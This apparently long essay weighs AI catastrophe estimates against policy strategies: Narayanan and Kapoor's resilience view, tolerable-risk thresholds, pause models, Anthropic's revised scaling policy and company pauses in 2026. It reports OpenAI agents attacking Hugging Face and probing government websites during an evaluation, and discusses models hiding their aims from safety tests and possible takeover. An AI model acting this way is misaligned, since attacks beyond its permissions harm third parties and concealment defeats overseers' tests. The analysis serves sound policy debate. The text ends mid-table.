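Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point for human attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they write that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Slow diffusion supports their predictions about jobs, but their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares.

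### Resilience and restriction

They call this preparation resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand a shock and limit the damage. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and got better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems.

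Resilience to biological attacks would mean screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any of this to happen smoothly by default. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they want governments to pay for defences that such places can't afford.

They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and even then it took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. A government that seriously tried to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and perhaps the publication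 of research. If it relied on these restrictions alone, a cheaper way to train models could leave everyone unprepared.

This contradicts the case for a halt, whose supporters think the concentration of AI chips in large data centres provides the bottleneck. The two sides also have different dangers in mind. A few months' delay is little use against a terrorist who can wait for the next open model, but it could be worth more to researchers who are about to train the first system capable of taking over.

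Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies partly by what happens if their view of AI as a normal technology is wrong. Transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research on risks would help in almost any future. Other policies, such as encouraging open models and spreading authority among several regulators, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend these too, and want governments to be ready to change course.

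### Whether the strategy needs a low number

Most of this argument holds however likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of an AI-assisted pandemic could agree that people would get around restrictions on models and conclude that governments should spend far more on screening and vaccines. Someone else might put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent but find little reassurance in slow adoption, because they expect all of that risk to come from a sudden jump in AI capabilities inside a laboratory.

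Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of catastrophe lack a sound method, call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

It is harder to do without a probability when a policy reduces one risk but increases another. Encouraging open models protects against concentrated power but increases the danger from an uncontrollable system, so anyone who recommends it must think the second danger is small enough to accept. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues more generally that people who say they can't put a number on a risk still act as if they had one when they decide whether to cross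 the road, and that policymakers do the same when they choose a policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to their principle that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the public, so those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Someone who privately thinks the risk is high could accept this principle. But a government that follows it must wait for widely convincing evidence, which comes too late in the scenarios that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

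Their view of technology has a limit. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that human control could break down if recursive self-improvement left no people in the process. He thought regulating this would be better than limiting computing power. So the leading advocate of treating AI as a normal technology would consider special rules for one kind of AI development, and how soon they are needed depends on how close that development is.

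The evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is mixed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR stressed that the figures were very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects arguments on the other side, including OpenAI data in which AI automates only short pieces of research and signs that each further advance takes more resources than the last. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because much essential work lies between the tasks that anyone can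 specify. AI that doubles the pace of progress under human direction hasn't removed that bottleneck, but it leaves less time to notice when a system does.

### The 1 percent estimate and the argument against a pause

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. They argued that developers have far more control over an AI than a parent or employer has over a person, because developers can read and change every number in a neural network and test it in as many artificial situations as they like. If parents usually manage to pass on their values, they reasoned, developers should do better.

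In a separate essay from the same year, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose argued that alignment researchers make progress by trying methods on increasingly capable models, and that a pause would cut off this feedback. Belrose also argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so capabilities might jump when it ended, and that countries that hadn't joined would continue developing AI.

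Later proposals partly address Belrose's objections. MIRI's draft treaty would control chips and research to prevent the jump, and the AI Futures Project's pause would come late enough for researchers to have advanced models to study. But neither plan has the government support it would need, and the objections remain strong against a pause by one country alone.

As for control, developers can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers mean. The 2026 break-ins show that developers can have complete access to a model and still fail to predict what it will do, which makes the claim that control is easy harder to defend. But the break-ins don't show that the figure should be 20 percent instead of 1, because systems that misbehave in tests may be quite correctable.

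### What ordinary regulation now contains

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a good example of ordinary regulation for frontier developers. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers still decide whether to release a model.

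The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how it is used, with strict requirements in areas such as hiring and insurance. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach can treat very different uses alike, because an insurer might use AI to decide claims or only to read scanned forms. But they want more regulation in many places, and Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

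Ordinary regulation also needs political will. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the American federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although people on both sides of the debate support all three. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. A president can restrict a few companies much more quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is part of the appeal of restriction.

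### What regulators tolerate elsewhere

In a world of 8.3 billion people, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, about as many as if everyone in Germany were certain to die. To see whether ordinary regulators would call such a risk low, we have to convert it into the units they use.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator generally asks for nothing more. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

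| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths | Yearly risk to each person, if spread evenly to 2100 | Yearly risk, if it all falls within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 million | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 1 in 740,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

At 1 percent, the risk to each person is somewhat above the British limit if spread over the century and ten times the limit if it falls within a decade. That gap is smaller than the figure of 83 million suggests, but it is much larger for accidents that kill many people at once. The same document treats an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its chance at one site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Spread evenly over the century, the 1 percent risk is a 1 in 7,400 chance each year, not far below that threshold, of an event that kills everyone.

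The comparison is inexact because the 1 percent is a judgement about an entire industry, while the British limits apply to single sites or activities, whose risks engineers can often calculate from records of valve and pipe failures. Even so, an operator whose plant exceeded the limit would normally have to make it safer or close it. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and wants AI treated like other hazardous industries should therefore ask for much more than SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans but not to show a regulator that the remaining risk is tolerable.

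### Three replies

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody can distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 0.01 percent risk, and at 0.01 percent the yearly risk is close to the level that the British regulator broadly accepts. People who say "1 percent" may only mean "very unlikely". In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan (a different Narayanan) puts the risk at "literally zero" because he thinks competition will stop any one AI from taking over, even though he expects recursive self-improvement within a year. The economist Noah Smith has said 0.1 percent.

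An unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. If the risk might be 0.01 percent, it might also be 10 percent, and an average over such possibilities can be much higher than the most likely value. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent but argues that averages mislead when the steps of a forecast are uncertain by orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. But expected deaths depend on the average. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.5 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the risk is very probably low, yet the average is almost 3.5 percent.

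American regulators have sometimes treated small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero, which the Supreme Court has allowed in some circumstances. Phillips-Robins thinks this is a mistake and that agencies should estimate the costs and benefits despite the uncertainty. He would also have them explain in words why a policy makes sense, so that the decision doesn't rest only on a doubtful number.

Another reply is that restrictions carry their own risks. If the baseline risk is 1 percent, a halt that removed four fifths of it would save an expected 66 million lives. About as many people would die during a 13-month delay, on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death. A low risk estimate is therefore a strong reason against a long halt for people who care mainly about those now alive and expect superintelligence to save them quickly.

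Narayanan and Kapoor can't make much use of that calculation. If the benefits of AI take decades to spread, pausing work on new methods would lead to few extra deaths, because hospitals and companies would still be learning to use the existing ones. Their objection has to rest on the effects of enforcement, which would concentrate the market in a few firms, expand government power and divert attention from other defences. These harms are serious, but their size depends on the restriction. Requiring a safety test before release would do much less harm of this kind than policing the world's chips.

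Another worry is that if even a tiny chance of extinction outweighed all ordinary considerations, a government would have to act on every extinction scenario it couldn't rule out. It would also face contradictory demands, because halting AI might itself have a tiny chance of leading to nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship. Phillips-Robins says policymakers should be wary of calculations that depend on very low probabilities of extremely large losses.

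This argument is strong when the probability is one in a billion, but weaker at 1 percent, because regulators routinely act on much smaller risks. Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid YR4 when its chance of hitting Earth was 2 percent. Tracking an asteroid is cheap, however, and the case for acting on a 1 percent risk is strongest for measures that are also fairly cheap, such as tests, incident reports and research.

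### A low estimate with more than ordinary measures

One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer thinks the book's near-certainty of catastrophe leads to the wrong strategy of seeking a ban and treating everything else as futile. But the reviewer also calls the situation dire, argues that alignment research is hugely important, and wants the world to do more to reduce the risk.

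The reviewer bases the estimate on a chain of conditional judgements, starting with a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 30 percent chance that present methods leave it dangerously misaligned, and a 30 percent chance that researchers then fail to solve the problem. The reviewer also gives roughly even odds that a major near miss would lead people to shut AI down in time, and an 80 percent chance that a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity if they didn't. Multiplying these rounded figures gives about 3 percent. A commenter objected that someone who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others.

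The reviewer also puts the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8 percent. Adding this to the 2.6 percent gives about 10 percent, which is in the moderate band. The 2.6 percent also assumes a strong research effort and a shutdown after a near miss, so it isn't a baseline risk. Without those two steps, the same judgements give 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22 percent. Some alignment research would continue under ordinary regulation, so the reviewer's baseline risk is probably lower than 22 percent, but it is well above 2.6 percent.

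## Choosing without knowing how high the risk is

Suppose someone sees a 60 percent chance that the baseline risk is 2 percent, a 30 percent chance that it is 20 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is 90 percent. Her average is

0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 16.2%

Under the common claim, she could defend any of the three strategies. The case she thinks most likely, a risk of 2 percent, calls for ordinary regulation. Her average, 16.2 percent, is in the moderate band, which calls for careful development. But 9 of those 16.2 points, more than half of the loss she expects, come from the 90 percent case, which calls for a halt.

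### When the average is enough

If each strategy removes a fixed share of the risk, however high the risk is, she needs to know only the average risk. For example, if careful development removes a fifth of the risk at every level, it also removes a fifth of the average. With the illustrative values from the earlier model, careful development is then her best choice, just as it would be if she were certain the risk was 16.2 percent.

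The spread of possible risk levels matters once an option removes different shares of the risk at different levels. Careful development might remove a fifth of the risk in the two milder cases but none in the 90 percent case, because alignment is too hard there for present methods. Her average risk hasn't changed, but pushing for a halt is now the best choice. If a successful halt would also remove only half of the risk in the 90 percent case, perhaps because researchers make too little progress before it ends, careful development is narrowly best again.

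| What the strategies achieve in the 90% case | Loss under ordinary regulation | Loss under careful development | Loss when pushing for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shares as in the other cases | 0.162 | 0.140 | 0.153 |
| Careful development removes nothing | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.153 |
| Careful development removes nothing, and a successful halt removes half | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.161 |

Someone who is unsure of the risk therefore has to ask what each strategy would achieve if the worst case were true.

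### A map of alignment difficulty and time

SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, ask which strategy is best for each combination of alignment difficulty and time left before transformative AI, rather than using averages. They define transformative AI as AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

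They compare three strategies, which only partly match those in the common claim:

- Cooperative development uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead. Those developers then use aligned AI to defend the world against dangerous AI. The paper lists Anthropic among the supporters.
- Strategic advantage means that the United States, perhaps with allies, nationalises its AI companies or takes control of them in practice. It races to build aligned AI first and uses its lead to stop dangerous systems from spreading.
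- A global moratorium slows or stops frontier development everywhere above a certain level of capability.

The paper grades alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques such as training on human feedback are enough. At levels 4 to 7, success depends on methods that are still experimental, such as interpretability. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. This scale resembles Anthropic's three scenarios, but the paper combines it with three time periods.

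| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment (1–3) | Moderate (4–7) | Hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development, or strategic advantage at levels 5 and 6 | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

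The time left before transformative AI arrives can matter more than how hard alignment is. If more than 20 years remain, the paper favours cooperative development even if alignment is very hard, because researchers may find a safer kind of AI and governments may learn to cooperate. If transformative AI arrives extremely soon, which in 2024 meant about 2027, a moratorium becomes attractive even if alignment is easy, because societies would have no time to prepare for misuse and a sudden change in military power could start a war. An estimate of catastrophic risk includes these dangers but doesn't show how much of the risk comes from lack of time.

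Cooperative development doesn't appear in the top row. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years and accepts the map has to choose between a national race and a moratorium.

But the map leaves out much of what makes that choice hard. It is based on the assumptions that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader has no initial preference among them, which SammyDMartin and colleagues call unrealistic. They think cooperative development would be the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest. A short deadline makes a moratorium even harder, because governments would have to negotiate and verify it within a few years.

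The paper also considers how easily governments could change course. Governments can turn cooperative development into a moratorium by tightening their controls. Strategic advantage is much harder to abandon, because a race destroys the trust that a treaty needs. A moratorium could give way to cooperative development, but if chips had kept improving in the meantime, AI capabilities might jump when it ended. The paper suggests that people who are uncertain should start with cooperative development, the more flexible approach, if circumstances allow.

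### Whether a modest chance of hard alignment is enough

A commenter on the paper thought that uncertainty instead favours a moratorium, even if there is only a modest chance that alignment is hard, because misaligned AI would do much more damage than a moratorium. On this view, cooperative development makes sense only for someone who is extremely confident that alignment is easy. The commenter made an exception for people who see a reasonable chance that a moratorium would permanently prevent beneficial AI.

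In the earlier model, even a modest chance that alignment is hard can favor pushing for a halt. Suppose the baseline risk is 2 percent if alignment is easy and 90 percent if it is hard, and a successful halt removes four fifths of the risk either way. Pushing for a halt is then better than ordinary regulation once the chance that alignment is hard exceeds about 12 percent. If the danger of a permanent halt doubles the harm from delay, the threshold rises to about 26 percent.

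A co-author of the paper replied that the map shows the best strategy for someone who is certain about difficulty and time. He agreed that misalignment is worse than a successful moratorium, but pointed out that an attempt at a moratorium can fail and cause cautious developers to lose their lead. Because governments are less likely to adopt a moratorium than the alternatives, pushing for one is not necessarily safer.

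This reply makes a large difference in the model when the push is unlikely to succeed. If a failed push raises the risk by one percentage point, the required chance of hard alignment rises from 12 percent to about 15 percent when the push has a 30 percent chance of success, and to about 39 percent when it has a 5 percent chance.

The author conceded that a full calculation, with probabilities for every level of difficulty and every timeline, would probably favour a moratorium more heavily than the map does, especially for people who give substantial weight to short timelines or hard alignment. Choosing a strategy only for the most likely square of the map is the same mistake as choosing one only for the most likely level of risk.

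### Starting carefully and halting later

Many people hope to put off the choice for now. Under their plan, developers would build AI carefully and watch for danger, and governments would stop them if alignment turned out to be too hard. If this works, the world accepts the downsides of a halt only when one is necessary.

Consider the woman from the opening example again, and suppose that careful development achieves nothing in the 90 percent case. She can support a push for a halt now, or support careful development and push for a halt only if evidence of the 90 percent case appears. Waiting is better if

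chance of noticing in time × chance that the halt then succeeds > about 7%

If a later push would have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that people notice the danger in time must be at least 24 percent. If waiting has cut the chance of success to 15 percent, because AI companies have grown richer and chips have spread, the chance of noticing must be at least 48 percent. Waiting could also raise the chance of success, since a frightening incident might change the minds of governments that had refused to act.

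Anthropic warns in *Core views on AI safety* that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", which is a reason to doubt that people would notice them in time. If such a scenario looks like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, good test results are weak evidence about which scenario is true.

Suppose a developer gives the pessimistic scenario a 10 percent chance, and expects a model to pass any given safety test 90 percent of the time in that scenario and 99 percent of the time otherwise. A pass should lower the developer's estimate only to 9.2 percent, while a failure should raise it to about 53 percent. Even if the tests were independent, the developer would need 26 passes in a row to bring the estimate below 1 percent. In practice they would not be, because a model that can hide its aims from one test can probably hide them from others.

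Anthropic's rule is to assume that the scenario may be pessimistic unless there is enough evidence against it, but it doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. One critic quotes Amodei as saying that stopping the technology is "just not possible" and argues that Anthropic is breaking its own rule, because nobody has evidence that excludes a pessimistic scenario.

The rule tells developers to assume that they *may* be in a scenario where alignment is unsolvable. The criticism would be fair if the rule told them to act as if they knew they were, since Anthropic says nobody should build very advanced AI in that scenario. Under the rule as worded, a company can keep building as long as it looks hard for signs of danger, which Anthropic hoped its research would provide, and can stop when it finds them. Any protection the rule offers therefore depends on whether developers would really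 stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A trigger commitment is a promise to stop or slow down if a stated danger sign appears. It is meant to remove some of that doubt. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft.

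Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

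Anthropic started changing the triggers well before it dropped the pause. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare those safeguards faster. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had left teams too little time to test thoroughly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records both changes.

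In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had described the capabilities that would require the fourth level, but had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the 2024 revision.

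Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy had led it to build better safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But other parts of the plan had failed.

The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. In doubtful cases, Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, which it could afford to do, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

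Anthropic had also hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and coordinate a response. Instead, governments moved toward prioritising competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

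The promise to pause had therefore depended partly on a political forecast that proved wrong. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current policy includes the same argument, that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

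thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments could be trusted. In Anthropic's defence, it had not yet reached the point where a pause would have left it behind less careful rivals, though according to the policy this looked likely enough to prepare for. Still, a commitment to stop at a set trigger is meant to bind a company when stopping would hurt it, and Anthropic removed this one when it saw that moment approaching.

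### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's current policy ties any promised delay to what competitors do. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon do so, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models have good safeguards, it promises to match those safeguards, and to delay if necessary.

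Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where a pause may be needed most but also has the greatest downsides. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", a position it clarified in April 2026.

The definition of "highly capable" is also hard to apply. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were at least twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automated AI research would also have to be plausibly responsible for a large part of the speedup. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI help merely offset a slowdown from other causes. It admitted that the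 threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

METR estimated in November, with great uncertainty, that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, which is close to the threshold. Borderline results like this had made the earlier thresholds difficult to use. Even a clear result would not have committed Anthropic to stopping, because its promise to delay also depends on its lead over OpenAI and others.

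### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused some of their work in 2026, but none of the pauses followed from a public trigger. In July, during an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI paused training again in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

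The July attack also helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a more capable swarm, no better aligned than OpenAI's, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and studying them to learn about such dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could allow alignment work to greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning favors slowing down late, when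 the time is most useful, but waiting leaves less room for error if the danger arrives early.

Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it, a goal for which he also refers readers to the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments. The evaluator step is the only one Anthropic promised to take on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that evaluators let outsiders check what Anthropic does but don't slow it down. Coordination between competitors might require an antitrust exemption from the American government.

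Amodei describes agreements between governments at several levels of ambition, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да*: bans on clearly dangerous uses, joint testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader slowdown or temporary stop. He considers the last unlikely in the near future, because compliance would be hard to verify and some country might cheat. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

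In October, after the essay was published, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

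These delays count in Anthropic's favour, because nothing in its policy required them and they came in the same month that it sold shares to the public. But they lasted only weeks, much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference, and a company can make up a six-week delay by working faster afterwards.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models takes 120 days to build and work on the next one stops completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 10 percent, a 60-day wait by a third, and a 90-day wait by 43 percent. Even a 90-day wait would not fully offset a doubling of speed. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers can do a lot of work during the wait without the new model.

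In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes writing some of this into law. The legislation would require risk assessments, audited tests and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and pace frontier development more generally. Such a law would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its pledge, because competitors would have to slow down too.

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible is much weaker than the 2023 pledge. It includes no test and leaves the judgement to the company. thezvi sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise such a situation and then stop. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, he objects only because such a pause can't be achieved, but if he would still oppose it, better verification would not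 change his mind.

Outside evaluators could help notice danger, because they don't lose money when a company stops development. thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised them, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can publish findings that a company dislikes, but they have no power to stop the company.

### Building the ability to halt first

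Amodei argues that a halt is not achievable, mainly because of problems with verification and cheating. Governments could work on both problems before deciding whether they want a halt. They could register AI chips, test inspection methods with rivals, and pass laws that allow them to suspend training runs. Barnett recommends these steps to governments that are not yet convinced a halt is needed.

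Governments could also agree in advance on when to use this ability. SammyDMartin and colleagues describe a moratorium that takes effect once certain conditions are met. Possible triggers are AI systems that can fully replace human researchers, tests that reveal a real ability to cause mass harm, or the first time a misaligned AI deliberately kills someone. They mention a proposal from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, for a treaty that would pause development only once AI crossed specific thresholds of dangerous capability.

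In the opening example, suppose people have a 50 percent chance of noticing the worst case in time, and preparation raises the chance of a successful halt from 10 to 30 percent. Preparation is then worth as much as removing a 0.6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the worst case has only a 1 percent chance of being true, preparation is worth as much as removing a 0.06 percent chance. That would still save about 5 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe were extinction. Someone with a low estimate of the risk could therefore oppose a halt but support chip registers and inspections, as long as these cost little.

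Preparing to halt AI has drawbacks even if governments never need to do it. Officials who can suspend AI training might do so to protect a favoured company or to gain control of the technology. Developers might also take more risks if they expect a government to stop them in time. And the ability to halt AI weakens as chips and algorithms improve, so governments would have to keep updating it.

Somebody also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and governments would face the same ambiguous test results that made Anthropic's thresholds unworkable. The outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. If developers can continue until a government proves that their work is dangerous, they can continue while the evidence is ambiguous. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, a developer whose models reach a dangerous level would instead have to make a strong case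 that the risk is contained, and independent third parties would judge that case. Developers would then have to wait when the evidence is ambiguous, which is closer to the rule in *Core views* but could also hold back safe systems.

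## Acting for the worlds where action can still matter

Some people who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe plan mainly for the cases in which people can still prevent one, however unlikely those are. They call this "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. Part of this reasoning is sound at any level of risk, but the reasoning is easy to misuse, and people have drawn quite different strategies from it.

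### Where the phrase comes from

In poker, an out is an unseen card that would probably turn a losing hand into a winning one. Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering use the word for any card or event they need to win. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy article from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, describes a tournament match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew a card that could damage either Ruel's best creature or Ruel himself. The obvious play, destroying the creature, would only have delayed Jones's defeat by a few turns, so he attacked Ruel instead. That left Ruel three points from losing, and Jones then drew a card that dealt three points of damage.

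The article explains the logic with the example of a card player who can recover only by drawing one particular card next turn. Without that card she loses however she plays, but if she draws it, she will probably win if she prepared for it and probably lose if she played normally. Preparing therefore has no downside, even if the deck contains only one copy of the card.

Jeffrey Ladish (2022) applied this to AI in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to a post Yudkowsky had published on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky had announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI, on the grounds that survival was out of reach and people could at best help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was losing badly, but he found it demotivating to think about dying. He preferred the attitude of a good Magic player, who knows she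 will lose in most cases but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

Ladish thought he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy and differed only in mindset. He also warned against simply waiting for the right card, because AI is much more complicated than Magic. Playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time searching for them: alignment methods that could work, exceptionally talented researchers, or forms of governance that would gain time and slow the race.

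### How much each world counts

Suppose someone thinks that AI alignment might be easy, middling or hard. In the easy world, almost any approach works. In the middling world, the outcome depends on how well people do the work. In the hard world, present methods nearly always fail.

| World | Probability | Chance of survival | Contribution to overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 100% | 10 points |
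| Middling | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| Hard | 60% | 2% | 1.2 points |

Her overall chance of survival is 26.2 percent, so her catastrophe estimate is about 74 percent. To compare two actions, she multiplies the probability of each world by the change that the action makes to survival there, and adds the results:

gain = sum of (probability of each world × change in survival there)

Worlds in which every action has the same result don't affect this comparison, so someone playing to outs is right to ignore them when choosing what to do. The easy world is one of these, because people survive there whatever they do. She still believes that she may be in it, but it gives her no reason to prefer one action over another.

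We can ignore the easy world only when comparing chances of survival. A halt there would delay the benefits of AI without preventing a catastrophe, so the delay has to be counted separately.

| Action | Effect on survival | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work on alignment | +20 points in the middling world | 6 points |
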